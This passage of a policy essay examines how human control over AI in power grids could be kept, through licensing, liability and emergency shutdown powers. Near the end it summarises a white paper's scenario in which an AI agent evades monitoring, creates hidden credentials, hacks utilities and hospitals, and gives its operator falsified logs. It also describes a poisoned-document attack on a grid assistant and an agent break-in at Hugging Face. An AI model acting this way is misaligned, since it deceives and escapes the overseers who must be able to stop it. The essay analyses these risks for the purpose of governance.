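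EASA and the NRC reached different conclusions largely because reactors and aircraft fail differently. Engineers can design a small reactor that shuts down and cools without help, but an airliner in trouble still has to reach a runway. The electric grid is more like the airliner, because supply must match demand from second to second, and if it doesn't, the fallback is a blackout. The NRC's reasoning about such reactors therefore does little to justify removing people from grid control rooms.

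### Whether a licensed person can intervene in time

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people who supervise automation often struggle to take over when it fails. Designers leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators lose skills they rarely use. Even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. If a computer makes decisions because it is faster or can weigh more information, a person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

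Studies since then suggest that some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A licensing test that focuses on handling the controls could miss a decline in these mental skills.

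Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of skill loss among doctors performing colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot growths. Before they had the AI, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the rate was 22.4%. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

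Operators also need to know when something is wrong. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 2.14 pm, and nobody in the control room realised. A neighbouring utility soon phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm. Technicians later restarted the failed computers without checking with the operators that the alarms worked again. Between 3.05 and 3.41 pm three major lines sagged into trees and failed.

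Just after 4.05 pm the failures began to spread uncontrollably, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The joint US-Canadian investigation concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority and equipment to make this cut, but they did not do so because their alarm system had failed without alerting them.

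The crash of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 shows that pilots may notice a problem and still be unable to prevent an accident. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had software called MCAS that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that MCAS used.

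By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told pilots about that switch. The crew used it, but at their speed the backup hand wheel was too hard to turn. They restored the electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Some commentators blamed the pilots, although Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A US House committee later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator.

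These were failures of conventional software, and both crews knew that the aircraft was doing something they did not want. AI advice that looks reasonable is harder to resist. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced group graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced group.

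Training in AI may not solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

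Neither experiment took place in a control room, where colleagues can challenge one another and instruments provide separate evidence. The error rates were also much higher than a utility would accept from a real tool. This could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Operators with a better tool would encounter fewer errors but have less reason to check each recommendation, as Aghion and Tirole's model of owners and agents predicts.

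Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical attack on a grid in which an attacker corrupts a document that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator with little time accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. Licensing could make this worse, because other companies generally have to obey the recommendation once a certified operator issues it as an operating instruction.

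Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting such damage by restricting what an AI system can access and do, and by keeping a way to reverse its actions. These measures help even when the operator does not notice the error.

### When a vendor updates the model

An operator who has learned a tool's weaknesses may have to start again when the vendor changes the model behind it. NERC's standard CIP-010 requires utilities to record a baseline for each important grid computer that includes its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise any change to that baseline and check that the computer's security controls still work.

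Whether a model update counts as a change therefore depends on where the model runs. If a utility installs a new version on a computer that the standard covers, the baseline changes and the rule applies. If the vendor updates a model on its own servers, the utility's baseline may not change. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article from a security consultancy, warns that such an update can alter the recommendations on an operator's screen without going through the utility's change process. Many advisory tools may also fall outside the standard, because it concentrates on systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes.

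Even when the rule applies, the required checks concern security, so a new model could pass all of them and still give worse advice about which power stations to run.

Another NERC standard, TOP-001, comes closer to what operators need because it requires companies to give their control-room operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. A utility could treat a model update as such maintenance, but its operators can approve an update only if the vendor announces it. Contracts could require advance notice, a trial period on past data and the right to return to the previous version.

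The rules for self-reliant reactors are stricter on this point. The company must ensure the plant's design still meets the criteria for its class, so it would have to consider whether new control software had made human action necessary again.

### Forbidding a design or grounding a fleet

Defenders of licensing can reply that it can work even when one person cannot react within seconds, because regulators also license designs and companies, and can withdraw permission from all of them at once. The pilots in the two 737 MAX crashes could not overcome the MCAS software, but regulators could ground every other aircraft that used it. China did so the day after the second crash, in Ethiopia, and other countries followed. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and kept it out of US service for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to leave pilots enough control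 to overcome it.

This is a strong reply, and it applies well to AI, since many companies may run the same model and share its faults. But regulators face some of the same difficulties as operators. After the Lion Air crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on pilots to follow the emergency procedure. It had the authority and a reason to ground the fleet, but it misjudged how well the pilots would cope.

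The disruption from grounding the aircraft was also manageable, because fewer than 400 were in service and airlines could cancel flights or use other models. If a regulator banned the dispatch software used by most of a country's utilities, those utilities might have no comparable substitute, especially if few people could still do the work by hand.

Regulators can restrict a technology much more easily before a service depends on it. The NRC can reject a developer's claim that a reactor is self-reliant without cutting off anyone's power, because nobody has built the reactor yet. EASA can insist on two pilots at little extra cost while airlines still employ them. If airlines had spent 20 years flying with one pilot, EASA could still order a return to two, but the airlines would first have to find and train thousands of pilots.

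## Liability as a reason for owners to keep control

Licensing rules specify which staff and safeguards a utility must have. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, leaves that choice to the utility but makes a bad choice expensive. A utility that expects to pay for a blackout has a financial reason to keep a crew that can run dispatch by hand, to log what its AI system does, and to maintain a working override and a fallback. If the potential liability is large enough, owners might keep effective control even where no regulator requires it.

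### Who would pay for a blackout

Suppose AI dispatch software overloads a transmission line and a city loses power for a day. Four kinds of liability could apply.

- *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. Customers would have to show, for example, that the utility never tested its override.
- *Strict liability* is a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. Courts mostly reserve it for unusually dangerous activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.
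- *Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness.
- *Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well.

Replacing dispatchers with software could weaken customers' claims. A utility is automatically liable for a dispatcher's carelessness, but software is not an employee, so customers might have to prove that the utility chose or supervised it badly. Companies can still be liable for their software's mistakes, though. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

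Customers would probably sue the utility first. In many US states, however, the utility's tariff, the terms of service that its regulator approves, excludes liability for interruptions unless the utility was grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. After the New York blackout of July 1977, the grocery company Food Pageant proved gross negligence and won $40,500 from Consolidated Edison, whose control-room operator had delayed cutting off some customers, a step meant to save the rest of the system. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court refused to let a tenant sue Consolidated Edison over a fall on his building's dark stairs, because his landlord bought the electricity for the shared areas. The judges wanted to keep the utility's total liability within controllable limits.

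Texans who sued over the 2021 grid failure faced further obstacles. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that the grid operator has sovereign immunity, and an appeals court held the same year that wholesale power generators owed no duty to retail customers.

The utility could try to recover its own losses from the software vendor, but vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. A vendor that charges $2 million a year would then owe at most $2 million for a billion-dollar blackout. In finance, JPMorgan similarly leaves its client to bear the losses of its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

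### How the size of the threat affects safety spending

In the standard economic model of accidents, an owner spends *x* on safety and faces a probability p(x) of an accident that will cost the owner L. The owner chooses *x* to minimise

x + p(x)L.

If p(x) = 0.1e^(−x), with all sums in millions of dollars, the risk is 10% when the owner spends nothing, and each extra million cuts it by about 63%. The owner keeps spending until another dollar reduces expected damages by only a dollar. This happens when 0.1Le^(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln(L/10).

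If the blackout does $1 billion of harm and the owner must pay for all of it, the owner spends $4.6 million on precautions and the risk falls to 0.1%. But an owner whose whole business is worth $50 million can lose only that much, whatever the court awards. Economists call such an owner *judgment-proof*. This owner spends $1.6 million and leaves a risk of 2%, twenty times as high. The owner saves $3 million, but expected harm rises by $19 million, nearly all of which falls on other people.

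| Most the owner can lose ($m) | Safety spending ($m) | Accident risk | Spending plus expected harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.1% | 5.6 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 0.5% | 8.0 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2% | 21.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 |

A liability cap in a tariff or contract has the same effect as a lack of assets. With a $2 million cap, the vendor in the example above would spend nothing extra on safety.

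These figures assume strict liability. Negligence can work better for owners of moderate wealth, because an owner who takes reasonable care pays no damages. If a court treats spending of 4.6 as reasonable, any owner with more than about 368 to lose will spend that much, since spending less would cost more overall, but the owner with 50 will still spend less. This advantage depends on judges knowing how much care is reasonable, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

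Limited assets also affect which kind of failure an owner prefers. Suppose dispatch by hand causes a $40 million outage in 5% of years, while an AI system with no fallback causes a $1 billion outage in 1% of years. The expected harm is $2 million a year by hand and $10 million with the AI. But an owner with only $50 million to lose expects to pay $2 million a year with hand dispatch and $0.5 million with the AI, so it prefers the AI. A manual crew is valuable mainly because it can stop a rare failure from becoming a catastrophe, and a judgment-proof owner has little reason to pay for that.

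Under California law, a utility must pay for property that its equipment burns, even if it was not careless. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 with potential wildfire liabilities of about $30 billion, less than three months after one of its lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. It later paid fire victims partly in its own shares.

In October 2019 PG&E cut off power to more than two million people in dry, windy weather to avoid starting more fires. The shutoffs show that an owner will halt a vital service when continuing it looks more expensive. PG&E faced less legal risk from customers who lost power, and in 2023 California's Supreme Court blocked a $2.5 billion lawsuit over the shutoffs. A utility that pays for fires but not for blackouts has a reason to choose blackouts too often. Similarly, the owner of an AI system could stop it too often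 if it pays only for the harm from running the system, or keep it running too long if it pays only for the harm from stopping it.

### Disasters larger than any firm

Even a very large company cannot pay the full damages from a big enough disaster. In the model, harm of $100 billion justifies reducing the risk to 1 in 100,000, but a company worth $1 billion would stop at 1 in 1,000. Weil argues similarly in the magazine Noema that once the damages would bankrupt an AI company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could be.

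One remedy is to require companies to hold enough assets or insurance before they take part in a dangerous activity. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are. If insurers cannot, compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the accident and careful companies get no discount. Either requirement may also keep out poorer companies whose work would do more good than harm.

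An insurer could easily check whether a utility rehearses manual dispatch, but would find the AI system harder to assess, especially if the utility cannot reconstruct what the system did.

Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard liability policy wording for US insurers, added optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. Insurers can absorb the losses from one utility's blackout, but a fault in a widely used model could bring claims from hundreds of customers at once. An exclusion may make a rich owner more careful, since the owner then bears the whole loss, but if the owner is too poor to pay, it mainly leaves victims uncompensated.

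The US nuclear industry pools very large losses under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of cover for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, every owner contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors in the pool and a possible 5% surcharge, the total comes to more than $16 billion.

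This arrangement gives owners a reason to care how their competitors run reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute whose inspectors review every US nuclear plant. But the owner at fault pays no more per reactor into the second layer than the others do, so the pool is better at compensating victims than at punishing carelessness. The value of the plant itself probably gives its owner a stronger financial incentive to be careful.

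The pool has never faced a severe test. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, and no accident has exceeded the first layer of cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress would have to approve any payment above the limit. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including clean-up and decommissioning, at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the US pool. A similar pool for advanced AI would have far fewer members, because only a few companies develop the leading models.

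In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which nobody could pay compensation. He therefore proposes that courts make companies pay in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller accident, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company had risked.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $10 million. It also has a 1% chance of causing a local failure that does $5 million of damage. If the local failure happens, the court awards the $5 million plus $1 billion in punitive damages. A 1% chance of paying $1 billion costs the company $10 million on average, which equals the expected harm from the disaster, so the company now has a reason to take that risk into account.

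A court that instead put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 would award $10 billion, and experts could easily disagree by that much. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but this award would be 200 times the compensation. Many companies could not pay it, which may be why the framework Weil was due to present at Harvard College (2026) in February also includes compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

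Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes higher punitive damages for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, a utility that failed to test its override would owe more than one whose AI system made an isolated forecasting error.

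Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give liability a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability addresses the central policy problem directly. The case for regulation is stronger for infrastructure than for most uses of AI, because utilities already have regulators, and tariffs already limit what customers can claim.

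### What the law covers now

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies sell or start using commercially after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones. Member states must write the directive into national law. Germany published its act in October, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

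Several of the directive's rules give companies a reason to keep control of their software:

- A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a utility could be liable for dispatch software it wrote itself.
- A manufacturer that can still update its software is responsible for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates that safety requires.
- If a defendant withholds relevant evidence that a court has told it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.
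- Manufacturers cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

The evidence rule is limited because a company can disclose only the records it has. But courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A company with good logs is better able to rebut that presumption.

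The directive would still leave most of the cost of a blackout uncompensated. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss or corruption of data not used for work. A family could claim if defective dispatch software led to a death, but a factory could not claim for a lost day of production. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes it. This defence could matter a great deal for AI systems whose faults researchers do not yet know how to find.

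The proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the rules on evidence, and sometimes presumed causation, for people who had to prove fault. The European Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). A year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

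In the United States, most liability claims depend on state law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot app could count as a product, at least for claims about its design. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide who was at fault. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the app's developer, Character.AI, has since filed for bankruptcy. Future claimants may therefore recover less than they hoped, even if they have a right to sue.

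Members of Congress have proposed several federal rules:

- The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. It would limit developers' strict liability if the company using a system had made a major unauthorised change, as PolicyRisk summarises it.
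- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

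The Hawley–Murphy approach is the most relevant to a utility because it covers companies that use AI. But recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a utility that let its manual skills fade gradually, as its competitors did, might escape liability.

### When liability works against human control

Fear of liability can also lead owners to automate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though few tugs carried them. A court might one day apply the same reasoning to a utility that refused to use safer AI dispatch.

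Insurance data already favour automation in driving. A 2024 study by the robotaxi company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles of driverless travel and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. If AI dispatch had a similar record, concern about liability could lead a utility to rely on it more, but the utility would still have to consider the risk of a rare, large failure when deciding whether to keep its manual crew.

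Owners may instead keep a person in place who has little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at a person's expense.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

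A utility could similarly station a certified operator beside an AI system that works too fast for anyone to check. This would do little to protect the utility from a civil claim, since employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. The vendor could benefit more, because it could argue that the operator should have caught the mistake. Under the EU directive, the vendor can't use that argument against an injured person, because another party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

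Liability also depends on victims finding the right defendant and on courts making that defendant pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, use the term "disappearing defendant" for cases where injurers never come before a court. In the model above, a 5% chance of having to pay $1 billion leads to the same safety spending as a certain payment of $50 million.

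AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could make this problem worse. In 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI is now being sued over its agents' attacks, so in this case the victim did find a defendant with money.

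The threat of a lawsuit influences owners, developers and insurers, and affects the AI system only through them. It would have little effect on a company with no human members, because nobody would fear losing their savings. It also cannot do much to prevent an AI takeover, because a developer that expected a takeover to destroy the courts would not expect to pay damages for it.

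## Government powers to seize, direct or shut down infrastructure

In an emergency, a government can give owners orders rather than rely on the threat of liability costs. It can direct a company to keep a plant running, put government managers in charge, or order a service to stop. However, legislators wrote most of these powers to keep services going, and the powers are poorly suited to shutting something down.

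### What the US government may order

The main emergency power over the US grid is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It works in four steps:

1. The Secretary of Energy determines that an emergency exists, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment. The statute also allows for "other causes".
2. The Secretary orders companies to connect their facilities temporarily, or to generate, deliver or transmit electricity. This requires no notice or hearing.
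3. The companies comply and recover their costs through rates that federal regulators approve.
4. If the order may conflict with environmental law, it expires after 90 days at most, but the Secretary can renew it.

For decades, energy secretaries used this power mostly for storms, heatwaves and other short crises. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has also used it to keep ageing power stations open. The first such order covered J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan, and came eight days before the owner planned to close it. The department renewed that order repeatedly and issued similar ones for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado. Campbell's owner put the net cost of keeping the plant open at about $80 million by the end of September 2025. Michigan's attorney general challenged the order in court, arguing that no real emergency existed.

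These orders were fairly easy to carry out because the plants still had their crews. But one unit at the Craig plant in Colorado had broken down less than two weeks before its order arrived. The department could forbid the owners to retire the unit, but the unit could not produce electricity until somebody repaired it.

The US government has also begun to treat data centres as a reserve source of power. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department authorised grid operators in Texas and elsewhere to call on data centres' backup generators. In a July heatwave, it told East Coast data centres to run on their generators, leaving more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

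Section 202(c) would be an awkward basis for cutting power to a data centre because its software was dangerous. The phrase "other causes" widens the range of emergencies, but every remedy in the section is a way of supplying electricity. Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, fits slightly better. If the president declares a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack that could disrupt the grid, the Secretary can order measures to protect or restore the grid's reliability for up to 15 days at a time. This might cover an AI system that attacked power stations, but probably not one that attacked hospitals over the internet while drawing a steady supply of electricity.

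Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make companies accept certain contracts and put them ahead of other customers. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, President Clinton relied partly on the act to make gas suppliers keep selling to PG&E, which was running out of money. Title III lets the government expand supply through loans and purchases. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that President Trump issued two determinations under the act in April 2026, one on grid infrastructure and one on large-scale energy infrastructure. The grid determination used section 303, part of Title III. Neither title gives the government a general power to seize property. The original act did allow it to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

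### The limit set by *Youngstown*

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given Truman the power to seize the mills. Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier.

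Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the usual test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. An order to disconnect a data centre would probably fall into the middle category, unless a court read the existing energy statutes as a deliberate limit on the president's power.

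The case also shows that an unlawful order can work for a while. The seizure took effect overnight because the company presidents complied under protest and the steelworkers stayed at work. The mills remained under nominal federal control for nearly eight weeks, until the Court ruled on 2 June. When the Court returned the mills, the workers went on strike for 53 days.

### British and European powers

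Britain has a wider general power under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations that requisition or destroy property and let officials issue directions. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations can't ban strikes. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

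Ministers can also use section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 to direct licensed electricity companies to protect their installations or to mitigate a civil emergency. This wording arguably suits a disconnection better than section 202(c) does, because it does not limit ministers to ways of supplying power.

In the European Union, most emergency powers over infrastructure belong to the member states. EU rules on electricity and gas crises require national plans and let governments override the market as a last resort. The EU has gone further on AI, where the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power covers access to the EU market but does not give the Commission control of a data centre, and the model's users have to find a replacement themselves.

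### Three takeovers and what happened next

Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of Russia's Gazprom, owned a large gas supplier, part of a pipeline network and western Europe's largest gas storage site, at Rehden. In spring 2022 Gazprom tried to transfer the subsidiary to obscure new owners, who ordered its liquidation. On 4 April the German economy ministry put the company under the trusteeship of the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks. The agency could vote the company's shares, dismiss its managers and give instructions to their replacements.

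The managers and staff in Germany worked for the trustee, and the pipelines and gas store stayed where they were. But in May, Russia banned dealings with the company and most of its subsidiaries, which then had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices. Germany lent the company billions of euros and took full ownership in November. The takeover kept customers supplied mainly because the state could pay for gas from elsewhere.

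British Steel, owned by the Chinese group Jingye, ran the last two working blast furnaces in Britain, at Scunthorpe. In early 2025 Jingye stopped buying enough coking coal and iron ore to keep them going. If a blast furnace cools uncontrollably, the iron inside can solidify and ruin it, so ministers had a few weeks at most. Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, Saturday 12 April. The Act lets the business secretary direct how a steel company uses its assets, send officials in by force if necessary, and prosecute managers who disobey.

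Jingye kept its legal title, but the workers sided with the government and reportedly turned away Jingye executives that morning. The government paid for raw materials, which reached the works within days. By the autumn it had spent more than £200 million.

The Dutch intervention in Nexperia went much worse. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen but owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. The Dutch economy minister feared that its chief executive was moving technology and production capacity to China, so on 30 September 2025 he invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which let him block or reverse the company's decisions. A court in Amsterdam then suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under an independent administrator.

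Both orders worked in the Netherlands. But about 70% of the chips that Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, mostly at a factory in Dongguan. On 4 October China banned exports from that factory. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff that they could refuse instructions from headquarters, and sold chips within China independently. In response, headquarters stopped shipping wafers, the silicon discs that the factory cuts into chips. Honda stopped a car plant in Mexico for lack of parts. On 19 November the minister suspended his order after talks with China, which had begun to allow exports again, but the split inside the company continued. In March 2026 the Chinese subsidiary complained that headquarters had disabled its employees' office accounts.

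| | Gazprom Germania | British Steel | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff obey? | Yes, in Germany | Yes, against the owner's wishes | In Europe, but not in China |
| Did systems accept commands? | Yes, through the existing managers | Yes, because workers ran the furnaces directly | Headquarters could lock out Chinese staff but not run their factory |
| Were the assets within reach? | Pipelines and storage were, Russian gas was not | The works were, but coal and ore had to come by ship | European factories were, the Dongguan factory was not |
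| What did the state add? | Loans, then full ownership | Money for raw materials and running costs | Legal orders, but no replacement for Dongguan |

Three conditions separate the two successes from the failure: staff who obey, systems that accept their commands, and assets within reach. The accounts dispute at Nexperia suggests why systems need a separate row, because headquarters could use its control of the company's computers to disrupt the work in Dongguan but could not use it to carry out that work.

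An AI-run utility could easily pass the test of reach, because power stations do not move, but it would be more likely to fail the other two. At a utility with few dispatchers left, a trustee would depend on the dispatch software to do what the steelworkers did at Scunthorpe. If that software ran on a vendor's servers abroad, the vendor's government could order the vendor to switch it off, much as China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips.

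### Cutting the power to a rogue AI

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly enough. The paper examines the common assumption that a government could at least stop a dangerous AI system by cutting its power.

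Colgan and colleagues use the term *loss of control* for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The term excludes criminal misuse of an AI and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the government can order an owner to act. They arrange the possible responses in six escalating steps, with cutting the power last because it costs the most and is the least precise.

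| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | Developer or deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts or access tokens that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on computers the developer does not control |
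| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre | Many private parties must act, one missed path defeats the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

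Colgan and colleagues already see signs of trouble on the first two rungs, because AI agents may be able to evade monitoring in tests, and they have obtained credentials their operators did not know about.

The last option matters only if the others fail, and the white paper gives four ways they could. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to act. The AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. People may also take too long to agree that they have lost control.

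The first five rungs would not necessarily fail independently, because a capable AI could deliberately cause several failures at once, for example by sending its deployer false reports or by persuading the people who would order a shutdown not to do so. The chance of all five failing together could therefore be higher than the 1 in 100,000 that would result if each failed independently in one case out of ten.

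### The scenario and its legal problems

The white paper's scenario starts with a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading AI model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but the developer cannot control the adapted agent, so rung 3 fails.

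Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of its access and rung 2 fails. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. Meanwhile it gives the firm falsified logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

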